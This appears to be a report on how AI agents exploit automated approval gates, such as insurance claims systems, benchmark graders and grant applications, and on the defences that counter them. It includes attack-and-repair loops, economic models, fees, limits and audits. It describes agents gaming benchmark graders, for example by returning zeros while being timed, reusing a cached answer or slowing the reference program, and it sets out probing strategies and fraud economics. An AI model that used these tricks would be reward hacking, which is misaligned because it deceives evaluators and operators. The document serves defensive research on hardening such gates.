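Verizon's annual study of data breaches examines how organisations patch flaws that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists as exploited. SecurityWeek (2026) reports that the median time to patch them fully rose from 32 days to 43 in the latest edition, and the share that organisations patched fell from 38% to 26%. The forecast predicts this longer exposure, but recent AI models did not cause it, because the data end in October 2025 (CPO Magazine, 2026). Organisations also had more of the listed flaws to patch, with a median of 16 compared with 11 the year before, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*.

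Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, reports that the credit rating agency Moody's found longer delays, with a median of 87 days for flaws with known exploitation and 107 days for others. Moody's used February 2026 data on flaws disclosed over the previous two years. Verizon's 43 days probably covers only the flaws that organisations eventually patched, because if they patched just 26%, the median for all the flaws can't be 43 days. All of these medians are far longer than CISA's current recommendation for the most urgent cases, which is to patch within as little as three days.

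A campaign against the print-management software PaperCut shows how much damage an attacker can do within such a delay. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World’s Cyber Defense Window* reports that the attacker started building exploits four days after a security advisory in August 2026 and broke into a real victim's system less than four hours later. Investigators from the company GreyNoise identified at least 440 compromised installations at 395 organisations in 48 countries. The first break-in was slow compared with the Zero Day Clock's average of one day, but the attacker did most of the damage by repeating the exploit, which a count of days to first use does not measure. The attacker gained full administrative control at only 12 of the organisations.

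Work on a fix can alert attackers to a flaw before the patch is released. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes a developer whose agents found a flaw before the public patch was available, working from only a rough idea of what it concerned. Open-source projects often keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix, but a rumour may now be enough for attackers to find it. Attackers can also learn about flaws from the patches themselves. In November 2026, Google described an attacker's system of agents that it had found on an exposed server. The system compared programs before and after security patches to find the flaws that the patches had fixed.

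Two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by millions of websites, went through most of these stages in October 2026. According to Financial Express' *PHP flaw exposes shrinking window to patch software* (2026), the vulnerability had reportedly existed for nearly 14 years, and researchers spent weeks developing a fix. Information leaked before the planned announcement, so the developers rushed out patches on 21 October. Infosecurity Magazine reports attempted attacks 19 minutes after the flaw became public, and Amazon detected one attempt four days before publication. Nobody appears to have gained from the flaw for most of those 14 years, but anyone who had not patched within 19 minutes of publication was exposed.

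### Why gates may follow a different pattern

Some gates should be much quicker to repair than ordinary software. When an insurer runs a single copy of its claims software, a repair applies to every later claim, and the insurer need not announce it. The developer of ordinary software has to publish a patch and wait for thousands of organisations to install it, and the delays of 43 and 87 days mostly measure that wait. Those delays are more relevant to claims software that a vendor supplies and each insurer has to update separately.

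Exploits of a gate are probably harder to notice than computer intrusions. An intruder may leave unfamiliar programs on a computer, while a wrongful approval looks like any other approval. Gate operators also have no catalogue like CVE where they could learn that someone had exploited the same loophole elsewhere.

A quick repair may also fail, as most of the patches in the BenchJack study did. If each repair in the insurance example has a 50% chance of working, the insurer needs two attempts on average. Even if it notices each failure immediately, the expected repair time doubles to 10 days, and the agents get about 10,100 claims through.

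Repair can take much longer when the operator can't change the flawed rule. Suppose a benefits agency's software correctly applies a regulation that contains a loophole. The agency may have to keep approving claims until the government issues a new regulation or the legislature amends the law. If that takes a year, submitters who send 10 claims a day will obtain 1,925 wrongful approvals in the model, and those who send 2,000 a day will obtain about 365,000. Noticing the exploit sooner hardly helps. The agency might also have trouble recovering the money, because the claimants met the rule as written.

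Sadler and Sherburn say legal flaws persist because laws have no automated tests, overlapping jurisdictions maintain them unevenly, and correcting them often requires a lengthy legislative process. Besides the Australian citizenship crisis, they cite New Zealand, which discovered in 2013 that incorrectly administered oaths of office had invalidated numerous appointments. These examples do not show how long a typical legal repair takes, because their definition includes only flaws that take weeks or months to fix. Governments can sometimes act more narrowly, as the Netherlands did when it stopped middlemen from collecting fees on some property-tax requests.

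An agency may be able to close a loophole faster if the loophole lies in how it checks the rule. For example, it could ask for a hospital's confirmation instead of accepting a photographed medical certificate, without changing who qualifies for the benefit. Whether it can do so depends on how much of the procedure is written into law.

### Forecasts for 2027 and later

Forecasts of faster discovery rely partly on tests of what models can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures time horizons for cybersecurity tasks much as METR does for software, but with an 80% success rate instead of 50%. In November 2025, it estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded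 both trends. The security research firm Lyptus Research estimates that the doubling time since 2024 has been 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

Small differences in doubling time lead to very different forecasts. Over two years, the time horizon grows eightfold if it doubles every eight months and about 34-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. AISI says its curve is not a prediction. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the latest models complete nearly all of those. The tests also provide little evidence about defended systems.

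AISI has also measured how long such abilities take to reach models that anyone can download. It reports that the gap in cyber tests is now four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. An insurer that can repair its software in a week would have time to prepare, but a government that needs a year to amend a regulation probably wouldn't finish before the ability became widely available.

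Several organisations have made forecasts that later evidence could contradict:

| Forecaster | Forecast | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Day Clock | Exploitation one minute after disclosure, on average, in 2027 | An average of hours or days in 2027, using true disclosure dates |
| Dick O'Brien, Symantec | Attackers start using agents to run whole attacks by late 2027 | Investigators still find people directing the main steps of nearly all attacks |
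| FIRST, an association of security response teams | About 51,000 new CVE records in 2027 and 53,000 in 2028 (medians) | Totals far from these figures |

The date of the one-minute forecast has changed repeatedly. In March 2026, the Zero Day Clock gave it as 2028. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported a forecast of one hour in 2027 and one minute "eventually", and by November the forecast was one minute in 2027. The Zero Day Clock has said that it fits an exponential curve to data from 2018 onwards. The VulnDB blogger quotes two of the site's averages, 2.3 years in 2018 and 1.6 days eight years later. A curve through these falls by a factor of about 2.2 a year and would not reach one minute until around 2036. An earlier date requires a much steeper fall than the site's long-term average, and may depend heavily on the most recent data.

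FIRST's CVE forecasts already look too low. Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) gives an upper bound of nearly 193,000, so FIRST had allowed for a surge. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports that in June FIRST forecast about 66,000 records for 2026 alone. The number of flaws that need urgent patching has stayed flat. Gamblin's *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) attributes almost all of the excess up to April to two organisations that had greatly increased their reporting. The total can therefore rise quickly without a similar rise in danger.

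Moody's analysts expect the barriers to fully autonomous attacks to be temporary, and think cheaper attacks could make smaller companies worth targeting. They give no dates, so these forecasts are hard to refute. The one about smaller companies would look doubtful if attackers still concentrated on large organisations after capable models became cheap and easy to obtain.

Figures for early exploitation and patching times in 2027 will help test the broader forecast that flaws will be found faster and stay exposed longer. The forecast would look wrong if attackers still exploited only about 200 flaws within a month of disclosure in each half-year, and the median time to patch fell back towards 32 days. To test the same forecast for gates, operators would have to record when an exploit began, when they noticed it, when they repaired the loophole and how many submissions passed in between.

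## Can gate designers find the loopholes first?

A gate's designers can use AI agents to find and close loopholes before anyone exploits them. Submitters can search with agents too, but designers know more about the gate. In recent experiments, agents closed many loopholes that stronger models could have exploited, but some of the repairs also blocked honest submissions. Many institutions now receive findings faster than their staff can act on them.

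### The designer's advantages

An insurer that builds its own claims software can read the code and the rules, and it has every past claim on file. Before launch, it can run thousands of false claims through a private copy, whereas a fraudster risks detection with every test of the live system.

The insurer also benefits just by closing the loophole, without needing a claim to pay out. In the earlier example, agents sending 2,000 false claims a day got 5,100 approvals before the repair, which would cost the insurer about $2 million at $400 each. Even if such an attack had only a 5% chance of happening, the insurer could justify spending about $100,000 to prevent it, compared with the $500 the fraudster's agent spent on its search.

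Designers can test a gate with little effort by spoiling good past submissions and checking whether they still pass. Rajan took correct answers to scientific tasks, spoiled them in known ways, such as adding noise or shuffling rows, and ran them through each task's grader. This required no language model. Five of the 40 graders accepted answers that were clearly wrong, and attacking agents had not found any of these flaws. An insurer could similarly alter the dates or amounts on genuine old claims and see which still pass.

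Attackers have so far used few of the flaws that AI helped to find, according to VulnCheck's figures. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports Google figures in which only 0.23% of all flaws disclosed in 2026 are known to have been exploited. These figures are weak evidence that defenders are ahead, because attackers have always ignored most flaws, including those nobody has fixed.

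### The submitter's advantages

A submitter needs only one loophole to exploit a gate. Suppose a gate has 20, and the designer's search has an independent 90% chance of finding each. The designer will find all 20 only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), and will miss two on average.

A designer's search that cuts the number of loopholes from 20 to two still helps. If all the loopholes are equally easy to find, a submitter then has to search ten times as long to find one. In the insurance example, this would raise the agent's discovery cost from $500 to $5,000 and its break-even volume from 6 claims to 51. The fraudster would lose money if the insurer shut down the exploit within 50 claims.

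In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue that an attacker using a model of the same generation as the designer's agent would probably miss the same loopholes, because such models come up with similar exploits. A newer model might find the remaining loopholes quickly, so the designer has to repeat the search as models improve.

Submitters can also act sooner, because they can use a loophole as soon as an agent finds it, while the designer has to devise a repair, test it on honest submissions and put it into service. If customers install the software themselves, attackers may exploit a flaw before every customer has the repair, even if the designer found the flaw first. An AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Help Net Security reports that one group of attackers exploited it within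 four days of its disclosure, and five more did so within a week.

### How an attack-and-repair loop works

Designers can automate both the search and the repair. Zhong and colleagues did this for benchmarks, using three agents called the hacker, the fixer and the solver:

1. Precheck: the solver attempts the task honestly. If it fails four times, the researchers exclude the task, because they would have no way to tell whether a repair had blocked honest solutions.
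2. Attack: the hacker has up to three attempts to pass without doing the task, and it can read summaries of its earlier failures.
3. Repair: the fixer reads the record of a successful attack and changes the grader to block it.
4. Validation: the solver attempts the task honestly again. If it passes, the repair stays. If it fails, the system discards the repair and gives the fixer a record of what went wrong.
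5. Repetition: the hacker attacks the repaired grader. The loop ends when three attempts in a round fail, or after ten rounds of attack and repair.

The hacker might submit a second photograph of an old receipt to the expense checker. The fixer could then add a check that rejects any claim with the same merchant, date and amount as an earlier one. But two colleagues may buy the same $12 lunch at the same café on the same day, and the new check would reject the second claim. The solver would reveal this problem only if it tried such a case.

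Fixing one exploit often leads the hacker to another. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asked for a faster program for averaging a large set of numbers. At one stage, the hacker's program gave correct answers while the grader checked them, then returned zeros while the grader timed it. The fixer made the grader check the timed answers too, so the hacker's next program computed the answer once and reused it. The fixer then supplied new numbers for every run, and the next three attacks failed.

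The hacker can read the grader's code, which an outside attacker usually can't. This lets a weak model find loopholes that a stronger one without the code would miss. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, hackers with the code twice found a way to fake a huge speed-up by slowing down the program used for comparison. A stronger model without the code did not find it in 49 attempts.

Fixers can also share repairs between tasks that use the same grading software. One task's final grader contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own. A vendor of claims software could likewise spread a repair to all its customers, which would partly offset the danger of many insurers having the same loophole.

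### How much the loops helped

Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash, then had the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro attack the results. On KernelBench, which asks for faster programs for graphics chips, the share of successful attacks fell from 76% to zero, and from 62% to zero when the attacker had descriptions of known exploits. These figures come from a single task, but all the tasks in the set share the same grader. On 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, the share fell from 39% to 17% without those descriptions, but only from 50% to 39% with them.

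Zeng and colleagues added a step before the loop, moving the grader into a separate environment and copying in only the files it needed to judge. The weaker model GPT-5.6 Luna then ran up to 15 rounds of attack and repair. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, succeeded on 102 Terminal Bench tasks. Another language model decided which passes were exploits.

| | Original | Grader isolated | After the loop |
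|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacks with known exploits described | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attacks with the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempts | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

The repaired graders stopped most attackers who couldn't see the code, but not those who could. An operator relying on such repairs would have to keep the code secret, which Hardt and colleagues consider a fragile defence.

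Later rounds helped less against attacks without hints. The first two rounds cut their success rate from 30.1% to 18.3%, and the next 13 cut it only to 12.1%. Repairing after each attack worked better than collecting up to 15 successful attacks and then making one repair, which left the rate at 24.5% with the same checks on honest solutions. Results were worse on SETA, a set of automatically generated tasks, where Opus 5 still succeeded in 35.1% of attacks without hints.

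Recorded model use averaged $1.45 per task on Terminal Bench, $1.65 on SETA and $4.42 on KernelBench, although these figures leave out some calls. Zhong and colleagues spent about $5,000 on model use for all their runs and tests, and at these prices even a small insurer could afford the search.

### Repairs that reject honest submissions

A falling attack rate can be misleading, because a gate that rejects everything also has no wrongful approvals. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, the share of honest Terminal Bench attempts that passed fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. One new check, which compared a program's calculations with a reference, blocked fakes but also rejected a legitimate variation of the method.

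On KernelBench, the final grader initially rejected every honest solution because the repairs had blocked a common way of submitting code. The researchers had used a fixed reference solution in place of the solver agent, and that solution never submitted code that way. After another call to the fixer relaxed two checks, 98% of Gemini's honest solutions and 92% of Claude Opus 4.7's passed, and attacks still failed. But when the researchers relaxed the same checks in an earlier version of the grader, Gemini's success rate in attacks without hints rose from zero to 61%.

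Zeng and colleagues reduced false rejections with three checks. A reviewing model looked for repairs that changed what the task required, the system replayed known honest solutions, and a fresh agent attempted the task without seeing the grader. Honest success fell to 91.2% with these checks and to 71.2% without them. In one case, a repair passed all 11 stored solutions but blocked a new one because the repair left out a file that the new solution needed. An insurer that tested repairs only on old claims could likewise block honest new ones.

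Even a small fall in the acceptance rate for honest claims matters at a busy gate. If an insurer receives 100,000 honest claims a year and the rate falls by 1.9 percentage points, as in the table, it would reject 1,900 more of them. If the rate falls by 10.9 points, as in the Terminal Bench study by Zhong and colleagues, it would reject 10,900 more. If correcting each wrongful rejection takes $25 worth of a person's time, the corrections would cost about $47,500 or $272,500 a year, far more than using the model.

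The designer must also ensure that a repair blocks the exploit. In one of Rajan's runs, a language model judged that new tests had repaired seven of eight exploitable tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one. A later version kept only tests that, when run, passed the correct solution and failed the wrong one. It produced such tests for 290 of 324 wrong repairs.

People make similar mistakes when they fix flaws. ITPro's *A quarter of security vulnerabilities are never fully fixed* describes a study by SecureFlag, which sells security training. About a quarter of 805,663 attempts to fix flaws on its training platform failed. Some of the failed fixes changed how the code looked without removing the flaw. Developers may do better or worse on real software.

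### The Bugonomics argument

In software security, finding flaws has become much cheaper than dealing with them. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, call the economics of finding, proving and fixing flaws "bugonomics". They argue that cheap discovery moves the bottleneck to remediation, which means checking reports, deciding which matter, writing repairs and releasing them. In simplified form, their cost model is:

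cost per accepted fix = (search + checking + repair + review) / (N × s)

Here N is the number of candidate reports and s is the share that describe real flaws. In an invented example, an agent produces 1,000 reports for $1,000, and 20% describe real flaws. Checking each report takes an hour, and repairing and reviewing each real flaw takes ten. At $100 an hour, the total is $301,000, or $1,505 per fix. Making the search free would save only $5 per fix. The work would take 3,000 hours, so a team with 60 hours a week to spare would need 50 weeks.

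Real searches also produce many reports that don't lead to a fix. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports about Firefox from Claude Opus 4.6, and Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities. If experts charging $100 to $250 an hour took between half an hour and two hours to check each report, checking alone would cost $255 to $2,545 per accepted vulnerability. Pesoli and colleagues offer this as an illustration, since neither company has published how many hours the checking took.

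They also warn against counting candidate reports as exploits. A report may be wrong, the flaw may be unreachable, or other defences may block its use. Opus 4.6's two Firefox exploits, for example, took several hundred attempts and cost about $4,000, and the browser's normal defences would have stopped them. However, Mythos Preview's far better results in the same kind of test suggest that AI models have become better at turning findings into exploits.

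The gap is even smaller at many automated gates, where a false claim that passes in an exact copy of the software is already a working exploit. An insurer's bottleneck would therefore be fixing loopholes rather than checking that they work, especially if the new rule could reject honest claimants.

### How many findings led to fixes?

The largest public record comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to let selected organisations use Mythos Preview to search important software for flaws. Anthropic reports some of the flaws to open-source projects itself and publishes a record of their status. The table uses counts from Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The November figures for duplicates and withdrawals come from VulnCheck's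 *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

| | Early September | Early November |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings in two months, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15. Only 0.6% of all findings are marked as fixed. Maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't heard about, but the share is still under 5% for flaws reported to them. Anthropic, quoted by Poireault, says it is "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Validation doesn't settle every case, and curl's maintainers decided that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner did not describe vulnerabilities.

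These counts leave out some successful repairs. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can see only the open-source part of the project, so partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and fix flaws in their own products without appearing in the record. Mozilla, which has staff and software for sorting reports, testing repairs and releasing them, fixed 423 Firefox security bugs from all sources in April 2026, almost twice as many as the Glasswing record marked as fixed by November.

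Smaller teams often lack that capacity. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that messages to the security inbox of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, rose from about nine a month to about 70. Linux creator Linus Torvalds said the project's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. The US government has started a programme called Gold Eagle to coordinate repairs, and at least five industry projects have similar aims.

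Pesoli and colleagues want whoever runs the search to do more of the later work, by checking each finding and sending a test and a proposed repair with it. They would measure success by accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time. A council or small insurer that hires a firm to search its gate for loopholes could ask for the same, since a list of 500 possible ones is little use without anyone to repair them.

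### When the gate needs a redesign

Some loopholes persist because the submitter controls the evidence. Isolating the grader addresses one version of this problem. In the original Terminal Bench setup, an agent could replace programs that the grader later relied on. When Zeng and colleagues ran their loop without isolation, Opus 5 still succeeded in 82.0% of attacks using known exploits, but with isolation it succeeded in only 5.2%. The lack of isolation probably explains much of why the earlier loop had so little success against the same eight exploits. BenchJack's patches also worked best on benchmarks that already had strong isolation.

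A good design can block a whole class of attacks. Mozilla's engineers read the logs of their AI searches and found that the model had repeatedly tried one way of escaping the browser's restrictions. An earlier change to the browser's design had blocked every attempt.

Isolation can't help if honest and false submissions produce identical evidence, because any rule that approves one will approve the other. In one Terminal Bench task, the agent must overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. Inside the test environment, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

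The expense checker has this weakness because the employee supplies both the amount and the photograph. Comparing merchants, dates and amounts would stop duplicate claims for the same lunch, but not an AI-generated receipt for a lunch that never happened. The company could add a detector for generated images, but as the fakes improve, the company would have to either accept more fakes or reject more genuine receipts that are crumpled or badly lit.

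The company could redesign the gate by issuing payment cards and taking the merchant, date and amount directly from the bank. An employee could then no longer invent a purchase by faking a receipt image. The company would also need to match refunds to purchases, or someone could buy a meal, cancel it and keep the reimbursement. The bank record still wouldn't show whether a meal was for business. For travel, the company could avoid receipts by paying a fixed daily meal allowance for trips in its own booking records, though it would overpay people who eat cheaply.

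Some honest employees will still have to pay in cash, and rejecting all their claims would shift the company's costs onto them. The company could have a person review those claims instead. If it kept approving photographed receipts automatically for cash purchases, an employee could get a fake receipt approved by saying they had paid in cash.

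## What do fees, limits, identity checks and audits achieve?

An operator that can't remove a loophole can still make it unprofitable by raising the submitter's costs or lowering the value of an approval. Most of these measures also burden honest applicants, because the operator can't tell who is honest when a submission arrives. The table lists the main measures by the part of the profit formula they change.

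| Measure | What it changes | What defeats it | Honest people it burdens most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | Raises c | Paying with someone else's money | People with little money or small claims |
| Deposit, refunded on approval | Raises c for submissions that fail | An exploit that nearly always passes | People short of cash or unsure of approval |
| Limit per person | Caps N | Extra identities | People with many genuine submissions |
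| Identity check | Raises the cost of each identity | Borrowed or stolen identities | People without papers |
| Less informative verdicts | Raises D | More probes | People trying to correct a mistake |
| Detection of near-duplicates | Raises q | More varied submissions | People whose genuine cases look alike |
| Random audits | Raises q | Having nothing the operator can seize | People who kept no records |
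| Delayed payment | Lowers V if a check follows | An exploit that nobody notices in time | People who need the money soon |

### Fees and deposits

In the insurance example, the fraudster with an agent makes $99.50 on each claim. A $100 fee turns this into a loss of 50 cents. An honest claimant pays the same $100, so someone with a 90% chance of approval would lose money on average by filing a claim worth less than about $111.

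A deposit that the insurer refunds on approval costs honest claimants much less. If the deposit is d and the chance of approval is p, its expected cost is (1 − p)d. A $200 deposit costs the fraudster $100 per claim on average, because half the claims pass, so the fraudster again loses 50 cents per claim. The same deposit costs an applicant with a 90% chance of approval only $20 on average, so any claim above about $22 is still worth filing.

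The deposit does almost nothing against an exploit that nearly always passes. If every false claim passes, the fraudster gets every deposit back and makes $299.50 per claim. The insurer would have to hold the deposit until a later check, and even that might not be enough, because if the insurer can't recover the $400 payout, the fraudster can lose only the $200 deposit. If the insurer holds back the payout as well, a fraudster who is caught loses $600, and a check that catches half the false claims removes the profit.

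Deposits also work badly where honest applicants often fail. In the BadScientist experiment, AI reviewers accepted 67% of the fabricated papers that claimed extraordinary improvements, at a threshold that about 32% of real submissions would pass. With a $200 deposit forfeited on rejection, the fabricator would lose $66 per paper on average, while a typical honest author would lose $136.

These averages don't help a claimant who doesn't have $200 for the deposit. The insurer could waive the deposit for people on low incomes, but it would have to check their incomes, and that check could also have loopholes.

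### The attempt to put a price on email

To stop junk email, Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* that senders use some computing time for each message. They preferred this to charging money because they did not want a note to a friend to cost as much as a postage stamp.

In their scheme, the sender's computer solves a puzzle based on the message, the recipient and the time. The recipient's mail program checks the answer and, if it is wrong, discards the message. The puzzle has to take moderate effort to solve and very little to check, and solving thousands together must not reduce the work per puzzle. In the simplest version, the computer finds a square root modulo a large prime, which is a number whose square leaves a given remainder after division by the prime. With a prime of 1,024 binary digits, checking an answer takes one multiplication,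 while finding it takes about a thousand or more by any known method. If each puzzle took ten seconds, a computer could send at most 8,640 messages a day.

Dwork and Naor tried to protect honest senders. Recipients could list regular correspondents, who could then email them without solving a puzzle. Anyone with a good reason to send bulk mail could pay a fee to an authority that knew a shortcut for solving the puzzles, and the authority could pass the money on to the recipients.

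Twelve years later, Laurie and Clayton calculated in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004) how difficult the puzzles would have to be. They estimated that a computer would cost a spammer about $1 a day to run, that the spammer would want another $1 in profit, and that advertisers might pay up to 0.1 cents per email. The spammer could earn that $2 by sending 2,000 emails a day, so each puzzle would have to take at least 43 seconds to prevent this.

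But spammers can also hijack other people's computers and use them for free. If they controlled a million computers, limiting spam to one message for every hundred legitimate ones would require puzzles that took almost six minutes to solve. Laurie and Clayton then examined the email that about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider sent on one weekday.

| | Spammers buy computers | Spammers hijack a million computers |
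|---|---|---|
| Time per puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Most emails a spammer's machine could send in a day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Honest customers over their daily limit | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Honest customers over the hourly limit | 5% | 13% |

The daily figure for bought computers assumes that honest senders' machines may be up to four times slower than a spammer's. The hourly figures are worse because many people turn on a computer only when they have something to send, while a spammer's machines can solve puzzles all night.

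Laurie and Clayton concluded that requiring senders to do a computation for every email would not work. According to a post on CircleID, Dwork agreed that hijacked computers had made the scheme unusable. In a talk on the same work, Laurie and Clayton estimated that charging one cent per email instead would come to $91 billion a year.

Later proposals required only some senders to solve a puzzle. Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* suggested requiring one for messages that a filter had already flagged as suspicious. Adam Back, who invented hashcash, the best-known puzzle system, used it to reduce the number of genuine messages that filters blocked, without requiring a puzzle from every sender. An insurer could similarly ask for a deposit only when its software flags a claim as suspicious. An honest claimant who was flagged would then face a delay or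 a small cost instead of a rejection.

Few drivers make more than one or two insurance claims a year, so a limit on the number of claims can stop a fraudster without affecting most customers. Limits suit email less well, because some honest people send hundreds of emails a day.

### Limits per person

In July 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced that it would accept at most six funding applications a year from each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. NIH (2025) said that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. It expected the limit to affect relatively few people.

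The total number of applications has kept rising. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports that more than 35,000 applications were under review for the January 2027 round, before the deadline for small businesses. The previous record was 33,640, for the May 2026 round. Cutting one investigator's applications from 40 to six removes 34, but the total still rises if 35 other investigators each send one more. These numbers cannot show how well the limit works. The total might have been higher without it, NIH does not attribute the increase to AI, and a gap in government funding in 2025 had disrupted NIH's schedule.

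The growth in applications also harms honest applicants. Most NIH panels will discuss only 30% to 35% of applications instead of about half, and applicants will receive shorter summaries of the discussion.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, plans to limit applications more often in competitions it expects to be popular, and will work with universities to apply the limits. A university with more willing applicants than places may then have to choose among its researchers. UKRI's *Demand management for funding applications* says the funder may, in exceptional circumstances, impose a limit after a competition has opened. That could waste the work of someone who has already written a proposal.

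The European Research Council (ERC) tried to limit repeated applications. Leptin (2026), in *ERC President explains stricter application measures amid rising demand for funding*, wrote that its panels had worked well with 50 to 150 proposals each, but some now had more than 250. Asking researchers to apply only when they were ready had not helped enough, so the ERC planned to make unsuccessful applicants wait a year longer to reapply. According to Times Higher Education's *‘Painful measures’ to limit resubmissions needed, says ERC head*, anyone who received a C at the first step in 2024, 2025 or 2026 could not apply in the 2027 round, and neither could anyone with a B from 2025 or 2026.

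A ban on reapplying after failure works like a deposit, except that applicants who fail lose time instead of money. It does little to deter people who are confident of success, but a very good researcher with an unusual idea may not be confident. Times Higher Education's *More than 1,000 scientists urge ERC to reverse resubmission rule* (2026) describes an open letter whose signatories feared that longer waits would "discourage bold ideas in favour of 'safe' proposals". Research Information's *ERC backtracks on resubmission rule changes after community response* (2026) reports that within weeks the council decided to keep the existing restrictions for its main grants and tighten them only for Synergy Grants, which fund small groups of researchers working together.

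### Identity checks

A limit on claims per person depends on how well the insurer checks identity. Suppose the insurer accepts two claims a year from each customer. If a new identity costs the fraudster $20, each claim costs $10 more and the profit falls to $89.50. With a limit of k claims per identity, fraud stops being profitable when an identity costs at least k × $99.50. That is $995 if the limit is ten claims and $199 if it is two, so a stricter limit makes a weak identity check more useful.

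Bugcrowd makes the same point about bug reports, that limits and sanctions "don't stick" unless the operator knows who is submitting. It limits how much new researchers can send and gives more freedom to those with a record of valid reports. It requires an identity check only after ten invalid reports, so most honest researchers never have to show ID.

Identity checks can fail even when the stakes are high. Employers usually examine a new employee more closely than an insurer examines a $400 claim, but the North Korean IT workers mentioned earlier were still hired. Identity checks also can't stop a fraudster who pays real people to use their names, although those people share the risk of punishment and may want more money for it.

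An identity check is a bigger obstacle for an honest person without an accepted document than for a fraudster with a stolen one. If 2% of an insurer's 100,000 honest claimants had no accepted document, a strict check would shut out 2,000 people. The insurer could let them visit an office or have someone vouch for them, but this takes staff time, and fraudsters may try the same route.

### Less informative verdicts

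An operator can make probing less useful by telling submitters less. If it rejects claims without giving a reason, fraudsters don't learn which check their claims failed, but neither do honest claimants who left out a date.

NIH is considering less detailed verdicts for a different reason. It wants to rely less on numerical rankings and give its staff more discretion over funding, according to Mondaq's *End Of The Score?* (2026). Applicants would learn only whether their application was in the top quarter, the second quarter or the bottom half, instead of receiving a final score and a percentile. Mondaq notes that this would make it harder for them to judge how competitive they were and whether to resubmit.

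Information theory gives a rough idea of how much this would hinder probing. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. A percentile from 1 to 100 carries up to 6.6 bits, while the three categories carry 1.5 bits on average. A submitter who sees only the category might therefore need more than four times as many verdicts to learn as much.

But even bare approvals and rejections can reveal a lot. The employee looking for the amount at which a person reviews expense claims, somewhere between $1 and $256, needed only a yes or no on each of eight claims. If the company took a week to respond to each claim, the search would take eight weeks. An agent with many accounts could finish in two weeks by sending 15 claims for different amounts each week, but sending 30 claims instead of eight would give the company more chances to notice.

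### Detection of near-duplicates

Duplicate detection adds little to an agent's costs, because rewording is cheap. Even if having to vary the claims made each false insurance claim ten times as expensive to prepare, the fraudster's margin would fall only from $99.50 to $95. Detection helps more by raising the chance of being caught, since doubling that chance removes the margin.

The insurer should therefore compare details that are hard to change, such as the bank account, as well as the wording. But a family may share an account, and a hailstorm can produce hundreds of honest claims for the same damage on the same afternoon. A match is a good reason to review a group of submissions more closely, but not to reject them all automatically.

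### Random audits and recovery

Random audits deter people who have something to lose. If the company thoroughly audited one expense claim in a thousand, submitting duplicate receipts would no longer be worth the risk for an employee who would lose their job if caught. Varying the receipts wouldn't help the employee avoid an audit, because the company chooses claims at random.

Audits do much less to deter a fraudster who uses stolen identities. If the insurer can't collect the $10,000 penalty, it can at most recover the payout. Each false claim brings in $200 on average and costs 50 cents, so the insurer would have to recover 99.75% of these payouts to make the exploit unprofitable.

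Research funders have more power over their applicants. NIH says it will not treat applications substantially developed by AI as the applicant's original ideas. If it detects AI after making an award, it may refer the case for a misconduct investigation, refuse to cover costs, withhold future awards, or suspend or end the grant. A university that depends on NIH money has good reason to avoid these consequences.

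An audit can reveal an exploit even when the insurer can't punish anyone. Suppose the insurer audits a random 1% of claims as soon as it approves them. If agents get 1,000 false claims approved a day, the insurer will audit one after 100 approvals on average, which takes 2.4 hours. If the repair takes another five days, the insurer wrongly approves about 5,100 claims, compared with 50,000 when it relied on a quarterly audit. A slower fraudster who gets five false claims approved a day would go unnoticed for 20 days on average.

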